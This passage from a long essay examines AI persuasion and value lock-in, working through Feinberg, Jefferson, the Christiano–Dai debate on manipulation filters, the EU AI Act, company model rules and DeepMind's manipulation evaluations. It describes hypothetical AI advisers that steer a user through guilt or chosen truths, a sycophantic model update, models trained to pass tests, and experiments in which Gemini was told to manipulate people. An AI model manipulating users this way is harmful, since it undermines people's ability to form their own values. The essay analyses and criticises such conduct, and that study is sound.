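One explanation is that a dictator who designs his citizens to approve of him has removed the main check on rulers, which is that their subjects may come to disagree with them. The citizens' approval is no evidence that he governs well, because they would approve however he governed. He could even let them vote him out of office, knowing that they never would. A commitment can therefore be impossible to escape even when the rules make it easy to revise, because people can be designed never to want to revise it.

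This could happen to some extent without a dictator. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may work similarly. If so, it needs new people whose makers haven't influenced their moral views too heavily. If most parents in 1750 had been able to choose their children's values and had passed on their own, perhaps few of the children would have grown up to oppose slavery, even if all the parents had meant well.

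### The child's right to an open future

Parents have always influenced children too young to object. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which limits what parents may do. In his view, adults can violate some of a child's rights before the child is old enough to use them. For instance, cutting off a baby's legs violates the baby's later right to walk down the street.

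Feinberg discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which Amish parents won the right to take their children out of school after the eighth grade to protect their way of life. According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), he thought an impartial court would want to send children into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible. Marta's tutor instead protects her way of life by limiting what her grandchildren can learn.

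In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum objects that a right to as many options as possible would forbid ordinary decisions. One of his examples is Shamina, who takes a better job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. She closes off some of his options but doesn't seem to wrong him. A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but it doesn't specify which options parents have to keep open.

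Millum also points out that adults have no right to stop others from influencing their preferences. For example, you may put someone off whisky by telling her about the risk of cancer. So parents don't violate a child's future rights simply by influencing what she will want. But they do wrong her if they brainwash her until she can't think for herself, because that damages her ability to make decisions.

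This suggests that Marta may tell her grandchildren why she loves the farm and try hard to persuade them, but may not use the tutor to make them incapable of disagreeing. Millum's main objection to Feinberg's argument is that small children aren't yet autonomous, so there is no autonomy to respect. The objection doesn't help justify the trust, which would also overrule Rosa once she is an adult and has made up her mind.

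### Jefferson on the living and the dead

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789), Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces during their lives. He applied this first to debts. If Louis XV and his contemporaries had borrowed from Genoa and squandered the money, he argued, the next generation of French people would not have had to repay it, because otherwise the land would belong to the dead.

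Jefferson used a table of death rates to work out how long an agreement could bind people. The table implied that half of all people aged 21 or over at any given time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years, after which most of the adults who could have consented would be dead. He concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that anyone who enforces one for longer is using force without right.

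Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law doesn't leave later generations as free as an expiry date would, because people can't easily assemble, their representatives may be corrupt or unrepresentative, and factions can block change. AI persuasion could be another obstacle, since those who benefit from an old commitment could use it to keep people from wanting to repeal it.

If a law against manipulation expires every 19 years, manipulators can end it just by blocking its renewal. MacAskill thinks technology might almost eliminate ageing, which would cause a different problem. If people stopped dying, the adults who made a law would always be alive, so by Jefferson's calculation the law would never expire, and they could bind everyone born later.

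Madison replied that the living have a right to the earth only in its natural state. When they benefit from improvements made by the dead, they take on an obligation that they can meet only by carrying out the dead's wishes for those improvements (quoted in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*). Fair courts and honest elections are improvements of this kind, so later people may have a duty to maintain them. But it would be strange if this duty extended to what later people value. If Rosa inherits good barns from Marta, perhaps she should maintain them, but she has no duty to love dairy farming.

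### Unamendable clauses

Jefferson's principle would rule out unamendable clauses such as Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law. The best defence of the article is that a majority can also bind its successors by abolishing the means of voting it out. If an AI campaign persuaded two-thirds of a parliament to end elections, a clause forbidding this would limit one generation's power in order to protect the freedom of every later one.

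The Katholische Akademie in Bayern's lecture *Self-protection mechanisms of the Basic Law* (2024) argues that the drafters wanted the clause to prevent a new regime from presenting itself as a lawful continuation of the old one, so that it would have to justify itself on its own terms. In the lecture's account, they never expected the clause to stop a revolution. In 75 years, the Federal Constitutional Court had never found that an amendment violated the clause.

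The clause protects people only if the court is independent. In December 2024, parliament strengthened the court by adding rules such as the length of judges' terms to the Basic Law (German Federal Ministry of the Interior, *It must not be possible for the rule of law*, 2024). But Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the court, told Kipp (*A Fragile Constitution?*, 2025) that this would achieve little if a simple majority could fill the court with loyal judges. A simple majority can still abolish the rule that judges must be elected by two-thirds of the votes. Grimm said of the European Union's values that "reinterpretation, rather than open rejection, is the actual risk". The same could be true of a society under gradual AI influence.

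Unamendable clauses can also protect injustice. Until 1808, Article V of the US Constitution forbade any amendment to the clause that kept Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. Even Article 79(3) protects more than democracy needs. It requires Germany to remain a federal republic, but France is a democracy without being federal, and several EU democracies are monarchies.

Germany's rules on banning associations are narrower in one way. By one count, its authorities have banned more than 150 associations, but the Constitutional Court has held that an association may reject the constitution's basic principles and say so publicly. The authorities can ban it for opposing those principles only if it takes an aggressive, militant stance against them. Like Carlsmith's rule about the dart, this rule lets the state stop dangerous conduct without requiring people to hold particular values.

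### Which commitments meet the charge

A commitment does not wrong later people in the way the charge describes if they can revise it, they know what it fixes and why, and it fixes only the safeguards they need to make up their own minds. The table applies these tests to five commitments.

| Commitment | Can later people revise it? | Is it transparent? | Is it limited to safeguards? | Does it meet the charge? |
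|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public law against covert AI persuasion that lapses unless parliament renews it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 79(3) | Only by replacing the constitution | Yes | Mostly | In large part |
| Marta's trust and tutor | No | The trust is, but the tutor hides opposing arguments | No | No |
| An AI that permanently enforces a list of values | No | Possibly | No | No |
| A population designed to approve of its rulers | Only on paper | Possibly | No | No |

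Marta could answer the charge by leaving Lena the farm without conditions, with a letter explaining why she kept it. She could also ask Lena to make sure any AI tutor presents both sides to the grandchildren. Lena might still sell the herd, and Marta would have to accept that.

The tests can conflict, because if later people can revise every safeguard, a manipulated majority can abolish them all. One compromise is to make the most important safeguards slow, but not impossible, to change. Sweden's parliament, for example, normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. This gives voters a chance to stop an amendment that parliament first passed in a brief panic but, like other amendment rules, it offers less protection against gradual change in people's values.

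## Filters and postponed deliberation as protection

Sweden amends its constitution through two parliamentary votes with an election between them, which gives Swedes time to think. The country is unlikely to be conquered or go bankrupt in the meantime. But if AI makes the world change much faster, people who stop to think about their values may lose money and power to people who don't. Paul Christiano proposes having AI systems compete on people's behalf, so that people could work out what they want later, at their own pace, without fixing their values now.

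### Letting AI compete on people's behalf

Christiano distinguishes deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes thinking about what one wants, learning about the world, talking with other people and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars. It rewards people for adopting ideologies that spread well and for relying on whichever AI is available first. Christiano fears that as AI speeds up competition, competition will shape people's values before they have thought about them.

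Rivals could agree to pause competition until they have finished deliberating. They would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later, and Christiano thinks this would be very difficult. His alternative, decoupling, is to let competition continue while trying to keep it from affecting what people conclude.

Suppose Marta and a neighbour both want the last free land in the valley. Each has an AI that invests, bids and handles legal disputes. Marta doesn't have to tell her AI whether she wants the land for a dairy herd, an orchard or a sanctuary for old cattle, because money and land would help with all three. When she decides, perhaps years later, she tells the AI how to use what it has gained.

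People can already compete first and deliberate later, but years of competing change them. With decoupling, they could live fairly ordinary lives in the meantime and let their values change slowly as they talk things over and raise children. Christiano imagined this lasting ten years or more, perhaps a generation, though he later conceded that this might be unrealistic. Unlike the long reflection, his proposal doesn't require the rest of the world to wait.

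This protection requires AI systems that are loyal to their owners. Otherwise Marta has only created another rival. Even a loyal AI might have to interrupt her with the questions she had postponed, because in a strange enough situation there may be no fact about what she intends until she has thought about it.

Competition also does some good, since people with badly mistaken views tend to lose ground to people with more accurate ones. If AI protected everyone's share of resources, a community that reasoned badly could keep its share and spend it on something absurd. Christiano still favours decoupling on balance, but would like to keep some safer kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be the best place to live. Wei Dai adds that people do much of their thinking and talking to gain status, jobs and allies. If AI pursued these things for them, it isn't clear what would motivate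 people to deliberate.

### Why persuasion fits neither category

Persuasion brings competition back into deliberation. When Marta and her brother talk about the herd, they may be deliberating and competing at once. He knows things she doesn't, and he may have good arguments for a view she would dismiss. But each can also leave out awkward facts or play on the other's fears. If each suspects the other of using AI to do this, both have a reason to get cleverer advisers quickly, even ones they don't trust.

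People could think separately, perhaps for a very long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other. When they met again, each might wonder whether the others had spent the time preparing to manipulate them. Christiano suggests that they could share detailed records of how they had reached their views. They could also agree early on not to manipulate each other, or not to race to get cleverer advisers. He expects this to be messy, and doubts that people can fully separate deliberation from competition. Some people would also lose from that separation, such as those who can afford the most advertising, and they would have a reason to use their advantage while they still could.

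### Restricting binding commitments

Postponing deliberation is pointless if people have already made their decisions permanent. Christiano would therefore restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible, even though he calls such restrictions paternalistic. People who fall for a bad idea can usually change their minds later, but they may not if they have told their AI never to let them reconsider. A restriction would limit the damage, and nobody would have to decide whether the idea had spread by manipulation, honest error or haste.

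Christiano thinks totalitarian states account for only a small part of this danger, though people often associate it with them. Dai describes how it could arise in a free society. Members of a religious or political group might lock in their beliefs to show loyalty, and others might copy them to avoid looking less devoted. An AI safety researcher who debated this with Dai expected people to use AI in such contests for status, but not to lock in their values, because groups change what they admire and someone who couldn't change would do badly in the next contest. Dai replied that most people don't think that far ahead.

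Christiano didn't specify which commitments he would restrict. A law might make the permanent trust Marta set up for the farm unenforceable, or forbid AI companies from following an instruction such as "never let me change my mind about the herd".

The restrictions couldn't cover every binding commitment, because decoupling depends on some. Before rivals know who will win, they may all be willing to promise to treat each other decently, but afterwards the winner has much less reason to promise anything. Christiano suggests that they could quickly agree to divide resources later according to what they would have agreed to had they never learned who won. A sensible rule might allow people to make binding commitments about how they treat others, but not about what they will care about. This would still stop people who have reflected carefully from binding themselves to convictions they have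 good reason to protect.

### How a filter could correct for manipulation

People who postponed their larger decisions would still encounter persuasive AI every day. Christiano expects them to ignore most messages from strangers and to have automated systems read the rest first and tell them what effect each message was likely to have. Senders might also have to accept legal liability or put down a deposit that they would lose if the message proved harmful. Suppose the deposit is £100 and defenders catch one manipulative message in 20. Each manipulative message then costs its sender £5 on average, and a million of them cost £5 million.

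The filter relies on Christiano's view that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker can predict that a message will mislead Marta, an equally capable AI working for her can predict it too and warn her or correct for it.

Suppose Marta is deciding how much her cows' suffering should count, on a scale from 0 to 100, and would settle on 50 after ideal reflection. Each argument she reads leaves her at 50 plus a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of arguments leave her between 40 and 60. An attacker drafts ten arguments and sends the one that will push her highest.

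The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the argument leaves her at 65.4. If her AI knows how the attacker chose the argument, it can subtract 15.4 and get back to 50. The corrected estimate is more reliable than one based on a single randomly chosen argument, because the largest of ten errors has a standard deviation of about 6 instead of 10.

But the correction is right only if the AI knows how many drafts the sender chose from.

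| Drafts the sender chose from | Where the argument leaves Marta, on average | After her AI subtracts 15.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an honest sender) | 50.0 | 34.6 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 59.7 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 67.0 |

An attacker has to write 1,000 drafts instead of 10 to roughly double the shift, so a modest advantage in computing power wouldn't help much in this example. But mistaking an honest friend for an attacker would leave the estimate about 15 points too low.

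Christiano argues more generally that if Marta's AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predictably push the AI's final estimate in either direction. This protects what the AI does on her behalf better than it protects Marta herself, because she may still read the attacker's argument and believe it. To defend her values, her AI would then have to give her stated opinion less weight.

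### Whether a filter can recognize a good argument

Dai worries most about a message that looks like ordinary conversation about what is right, but that an AI has optimized to lead to a particular conclusion. Suppose Marta's AI sees an argument that would leave her at about 65. An attacker may have sent the best of ten drafts, in which case she should be at 50, or an honest friend may have shown her something she had missed, in which case she should be at 65. The AI can't tell which happened because it can't see any rejected drafts.

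Christiano thinks the difficulty arises only when the right answer depends on something that other people know and Marta and her AI don't. Her AI could write ten arguments of its own to compare with the friend's, but this would show only that the friend's argument was unusually persuasive, and a real moral insight might be too. Dai believes that telling a merely persuasive argument from a real insight may require a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning good, and nobody has one.

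Christiano also expects a pattern to emerge over time. If ten honest arguments have independent errors, those errors will usually average within about 3 points of zero, while those in ten of the attacker's arguments will average about 15. This would quickly expose the attacker if Marta's AI could measure the errors, but to do that it would have to know that she belongs at 50. If she belongs at 65, a run of honest arguments will push her upward too.

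Factual claims are easier to handle because the AI can look for evidence. One reader of *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, an essay on protecting people's control over their beliefs and actions, expects that better access to information will reduce factual manipulation. But the reader doubts that there is any simple equivalent of fact-checking for influence on values.

The researcher who debated lock-in with Dai suggested that an AI could point out when an argument was one-sided and offer to show the other side, or tell the user that a different letter would have convinced them of the opposite. Dai replied that people can fall for bad counterarguments too. Marta's friends might stop sending her their ideas for fear that her AI would talk her into the opposite view.

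A cruder filter would limit how fast an AI can reply and how long its messages can be. *Links For July 2026 (Part 2)* (2026) notes that AI persuaders fall back to human level when they have to match human speed and message length. Marta could set these limits without judging which arguments were good. They would stop an AI from overwhelming her with claims, but it could still draft ten short messages every evening for a year and send her the best one each time.

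### Filters that steer moral progress

Dai imagined a filter that might work by modeling what a person would naturally say and treating anything unusual as a sign that someone has manipulated them. Christiano would rather judge a message by its likely effects than by whether its sender seems compromised. But he accepted that for moral discussions, his proposal would look much like Dai's.

Suppose Marta has honestly changed her mind about the cows and wants to tell her brother. Her AI warns her that this isn't what his AI filter predicts she will say, and that saying it will make the filter more likely to block her in future. She talks about milk prices instead. If enough people do the same, filters' predictions will shape what people say to each other, and moral progress will follow those predictions instead of people's own thinking.

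A filter trained in 1750 on what respectable merchants normally said would probably have flagged a Quaker who condemned slavery. A good filter would have to predict how people's values might properly change, which is much harder than predicting what they will say tomorrow. An interview published by Forethought describes a similar problem in AI moral reasoning, where rejecting conclusions that seem weird could lock in something mediocre.

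Mistakes in the first filters might also be hard to correct. If Marta's brother thinks his filter is too strict and proposes a better one, her filter may treat the proposal as an attack. Neither sibling can then tell whether the other is trying to improve the filters or get past them.

Some people would want a strict filter. One writer imagines a pastor who asks an AI how to keep his congregation faithful and gets a detailed plan for filtering what they read and monitoring them for doubts. If AI could also provide excellent novels and tutors that never challenged the faith, the congregation would give up little by following the plan. The writer thinks most people would rather keep a belief central to their identity than follow a principle such as "believe what you would believe if you were better informed", and would switch to another AI if theirs told them their faith was unfounded. A filter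 that obeys its user can therefore produce the lock-in Christiano wants to prevent.

### Whether discussion would pause and trust recover

Part of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. Christiano was thinking of people under attack as they went about their ordinary business, while Dai was thinking of people trying to answer moral questions together. Christiano hoped that people would mostly leave those questions until the period of fastest change was over. Until then, they could tell their AIs not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good.

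Christiano worried more about whether people would wait than about whether they could trust each other again afterwards. They might keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to interfere. That seems likely, since people already ask AI for moral verdicts on their partners and relatives.

If trust broke down, small groups whose members knew each other well could still reason together, but they might be unable to convince anyone else of what they had learned. Records of how they reached their conclusions would help only if outsiders could be sure that nobody had faked the records or manipulated the group.

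Christiano's defence also depends on attackers and defenders having roughly equal AI. He compares the problem to computer security, and thinks it isn't especially hard in principle but may prove too hard for civilization to cope with. Ginis and Klein make a similar comparison in an opinion piece for the newspaper *De Standaard*. Anthropic had just announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical systems. Ginis and Klein call for a coalition to protect people's minds, like the one organisations formed to protect software from AI-driven threats.

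Sharing the best models with defenders would narrow the gap in capability between them and attackers. But nobody can fix a weakness in human judgment the way a software company fixes a flaw, by sending the same repair to every customer. The company that runs Marta's adviser also has a year of her conversations, so it may have more information about her than another company's filter does. If the same company provides both the adviser and the filter, equal capability won't protect her from that company.

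Christiano accepts that protection would be uneven. The people who are easiest to manipulate might lose their influence over the future for a while, then regain it through governments that still cared about their welfare. But until then, those governments would make decisions with little influence from the people who most needed protection.

### The case for a long pause

Dai thinks defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. An AI with a true theory of metaphilosophy could correct errors in people's reasoning and help them resist bad arguments. Fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics still haven't settled basic questions, so Dai expects the work to take at least several decades. He therefore favours pausing AI development for that long, and hopes people will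 also find ways to enhance human intelligence during the pause. A pause wouldn't require anyone to commit to fixed values, and people could keep changing their minds without facing ever more capable persuaders.

But even a successful theory might not win general acceptance. One critic expects many people to judge it by whether it contradicts beliefs they already hold. Winning them over might then take persuasion that works equally well for false views. Another critic doubts there is a good theory to find. Dai accepts that there might not be, but would find this very strange, since it would leave no agreed way to judge an argument even in fields that seem to have objective answers. He hopes decades of research would at least explain why.

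AI might do the philosophy faster. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks it reasonably likely that AI could do good philosophy, even though there is generally no way to verify the answers. Dai accepts that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. But people can assess that progress only with their own judgment, which an AI may find easier to exploit than to satisfy honestly. One proposed remedy is to penalize an AI in training whenever people approve of an argument that is provably wrong. This might teach the AI to be right without being especially persuasive, but the person who proposed it doubts it would work.

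Will MacAskill supports slowing AI development but thinks the first months of delay would be the most valuable. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the delay, extending it from six months to a year adds as much benefit as extending it from one decade to two, and is far easier to achieve. Dai replies that several problems may all need solving, and illustrates the effect with a formula. If the formula gives the chance of solving one problem after a pause measured in years, that chance is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty. The chance of solving four independent problems is the fourth power of these figures, or about 6%, 32% and 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

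These figures are only illustrative, but even with four problems, a one-year pause raises the chance of solving all of them from 6.3% to 8.1%. How much delay is justified also depends on how dangerous AI persuasion is. The researcher who debated Dai thought AI alignment was about 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to be an existential problem, while Dai thought it was between one and five times as likely. In giving persuasion a lower estimate, the researcher assumed that people would have to use AI this way, defences would have to fail, and the damage would have to be catastrophic.

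Other critics doubt that governments could agree on a pause of even a few years, or that a few decades would be enough to solve problems people have failed to solve for centuries. If there is no pause, Dai would especially want AI that gives good strategic advice, including on which questions to ask. But people would still need a way to tell whether the advice was trustworthy, and leaders and the public would have to be willing to follow it.

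## Laws, company rules and tools against manipulation

There is no long pause in AI development, so people who want protection from AI persuasion have to rely on laws, company rules and tools. Two versions of Marta's adviser can serve as tests of these protections. One steers her toward guilt because that prolongs her conversations. The other tells her only true things, but picks the ones most likely to make her sell the herd.

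### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans the sale or use of an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- **Technique:** the system works below a person's awareness, or uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive methods.
- **Distortion:** it materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
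- **Decision:** it causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- **Harm:** this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies only if every condition is met, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. Despite the word "purposefully" in the ban, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that it applies even without an intention to manipulate. The wording quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. This matters for the guilt adviser, whose makers only trained it to keep people talking.

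A regulator could plausibly argue that this adviser used a manipulative technique and that Marta would otherwise have kept her herd. Harm would be harder to show. If she sold at a heavy loss, the financial loss would count as harm. If she got a good price and is happy, the regulator would have to argue that losing the farm seriously harmed her, even though she no longer minds. The Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, so a year of small pushes could fall under the ban. But the pushes must lead to a harmful decision, so the ban doesn't cover a change in values that leads to no such decision.

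The adviser that tells only chosen truths is a less certain case. Hiding the farm in the next valley might count as deception, but the European Commission's guidelines on the ban aren't binding. LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act's general exceptions, including one for national security, also apply to this ban. A government's own persuasive AI might therefore be exempt.

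Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is enough to deter a large company if somebody notices the problem, but Marta has no complaint to make in December.

### What companies tell their models

Company rules can forbid a method before it does harm. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its AI to behave. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not turn it against the people using it. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should by default never psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions, a rule that would exclude the guilt adviser.

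Under the constitution, Claude should also have no hidden agendas and should volunteer information that users would probably want, which counts against hiding the farm in the next valley. Claude should by default keep its opinions on contested political questions, such as abortion, to itself. If it is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. This test resembles asking whether Marta would accept the change once she knew how it came about, and it has the same weakness, because by December she might be grateful for what the adviser did.

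OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a similar document, aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. OpenAI tells its models not to steer users with an agenda and to help them make their own decisions. It says that selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints can be forms of steering, which is almost exactly what Marta's adviser does when it chooses which truths to tell her. OpenAI promises that customization won't override its more important rules, but only in its own consumer products. It encourages but doesn't require outside developers to do the same, though they must follow its usage policies. If a small farming company built Marta's adviser on an OpenAI model, she might have less protection than she would in ChatGPT.

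Written rules also depend on training to put them into practice. OpenAI's rules already told its models not to be sycophantic when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered people. In an article described in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany complains that Anthropic's constitution gives little detail about its role in training and avoids hard questions, such as what happens if Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to public trust.

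### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

Some developers also set capability thresholds, which require extra precautions once a model can do serious damage. Under its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The company dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and instead addresses it through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

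Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, and this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model publicly, DeepMind would have to add safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable. An internal body would judge that case. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

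The threshold refers to change "over the course of interactions", so it could cover a year of conversations as well as a single one. But it is in the part of the framework on misuse, which deals with people exploiting the model, so it might not apply to an AI adviser that shifted millions of people's values by accident.

DeepMind also recommends less costly security for this threshold than for some others, partly because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning makes sense for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose, but less so for a gradual change in values, because the values of the people who would have to organize the defence may be changing too.

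Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it was more effective at manipulating people than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The report distinguishes harm to people's ability to reason from later harm, such as lost money, and says the framework focuses on the second kind.

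### How developers measure manipulation

The research behind that assessment, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), examined both kinds of harm in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people and to avoid deception with the other half.

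The researchers recorded whether people changed their minds and whether they would act on their new views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. Participants believed these choices were real, but the charities, funds and supplements were invented. Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to guilt.

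The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the extra manipulation often had no detectable effect on the outcome. On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. The AI had the most effect on investment choices and the least on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

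A company therefore can't judge a model's influence only by counting its manipulative replies. Appeals to guilt even correlated with less change in people's views, while attacks on other groups correlated with more. But the AI may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting, so the result shouldn't reassure Marta much.

Akbulut and colleagues couldn't ethically cause serious harm, so they measured small, apparent losses instead. The EU's ban applies only where there is significant harm, so a laboratory can't directly produce the outcome the law covers. The outcome measures also don't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. They might register the adviser that chooses which truths to tell as effective, but a search for guilt trips and false promises could turn up nothing in any of its replies.

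These tests measure beliefs and choices after one conversation. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that DeepMind is still working out how to ethically test influence on deeply held personal beliefs. Such tests would come closer to measuring effects on values.

### Tools that watch over one person

AI could also help people notice influence for themselves. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes tools called "angels on the shoulder", meant to help people make decisions they would endorse. One is a recommender that asks users which posts were worthwhile a few days after they see them, and learns from their answers as well as from what attracts them. It might ask Omar on Friday whether Monday's poker videos were a good use of his evening. Another tool prepares a briefing before a decision. Marta's could include the farm in the next valley. The paper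 also describes a tutor, and a coach that mostly asks questions.

The most ambitious tool is a "guardian angel", which would watch a person's messages, documents and calendar for signs of a mistake. Depending on the danger, it might do nothing, ask a question or give a warning. If Marta were about to sign the sale papers late at night after two hours with her adviser, it could suggest that she wait until she had talked to her brother. This could stop her from acting on a shift in priorities that would have faded by morning.

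A tool like this would know more about Marta than her adviser does. Forethought calls versions that constrain or manipulate people "fallen angels". In its sketches, sensitive data stays on the user's device where possible, and some tools stay silent until the user asks for help. It also wants makers to earn trust by showing where their information comes from and how well their tools have worked. These precautions would make spying and lying harder, but they wouldn't stop a tool from learning to change what Marta approves of as the easiest way to win her approval. Waiting a few days before asking whether she approves filters out passing moods, but not lasting changes in her values.

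The guardian angel would also compare her actions with her stated values, so it would have to decide whether to hold her to her January values or accept each new one, which is Lang's Anchoring Problem. It would be safer if its seller had no stake in her other AI systems, if it were funded by subscription rather than advertising, and if she could see and correct its record of her values. Even then, people who are already sure of themselves might never install it. Forethought suspects that those who would gain most from help with reflection may be among the least likely to use it.

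### Tools that check what everyone reads

Forethought has also sketched tools for groups. Longterm Wiki's *Design Sketches for Collective Epistemics* lists five and describes them as a way to make honesty the best policy by helping people reliably catch and penalize lies. Each could also mislead people if the wrong person controlled it, so the table includes a possible safeguard for each.

| Tool | How it could work | How someone could abuse it | Possible safeguard |
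|---|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Readers add corrections to any post or page | Organized groups vote for misleading notes | Show a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Software marks wording that persuades without evidence | Its maker marks only one side's wording | Test it on matching arguments for opposite conclusions |
| Reliability tracking | Software checks a source's past claims against what happened | Its maker leaves out awkward claims | Publish every claim behind a score |
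| Tests of epistemic virtue | Testers grade AI models on honesty and on admitting uncertainty | Developers train models to pass the test | Keep some questions secret and replace them often |
| Provenance tracing | Software follows a claim back to its origin | Someone plants a false origin | Let readers open the original and compare several tracers |

These tools would work best on factual claims. Reliability tracking could show that an adviser's forecasts of milk prices were usually wrong, but no later event will prove that cows matter more than farms. Provenance tracing could confirm that the story about the calves came from a sound study, but it wouldn't show Marta why she heard it on the night her daughter left. Community notes might help more, since another farmer could add the fact that the adviser left out. But they require agreement between opposing camps, which protects people only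 while the camps stay different. If the same AI has moved both camps in the same direction, they may agree on the error.

Like Christiano's filters, these tools would need safeguards against their own makers. People could choose among competing tools, and outsiders could test them for bias, but these safeguards would be much less useful if every tool ran on the same model.

### Change that people end up approving

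Suppose the adviser moves Marta by a tenth of a point each evening on a 100-point scale of how much she cares about the cows compared with the farm. If the effects add up, she will have moved 30 points after 300 evenings. No single reply looks like manipulation, and nothing that follows seems like a loss to her. When she is asked through a tool whether she is happy with her choices, she says yes.

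A short test would almost certainly miss this. If people's scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would need about 640,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one evening's effect, but fewer than ten in each group to detect the whole year's effect. The cheapest way to find slow change is therefore to follow a modest number of people for a long time, which developers could do with their own users.

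Finding that someone's values have changed wouldn't show that they were corrupted. A law against changes that people approve of would require officials to tell people content with their new values that those values are wrong, which would come close to fixing values by law.

Regulators could avoid this by judging the method instead of the result. They could require companies to record what an adviser's training rewarded and to keep a sample of the statements it considered and rejected. Outside auditors could find that the adviser brought up the calves because Marta was missing her daughter, and that it repeatedly chose not to mention the farm in the next valley. Marta might read the audit and still be glad she sold the herd. But her brother, and anyone else thinking of using the adviser, could read the audit before the adviser had spent a year influencing them.
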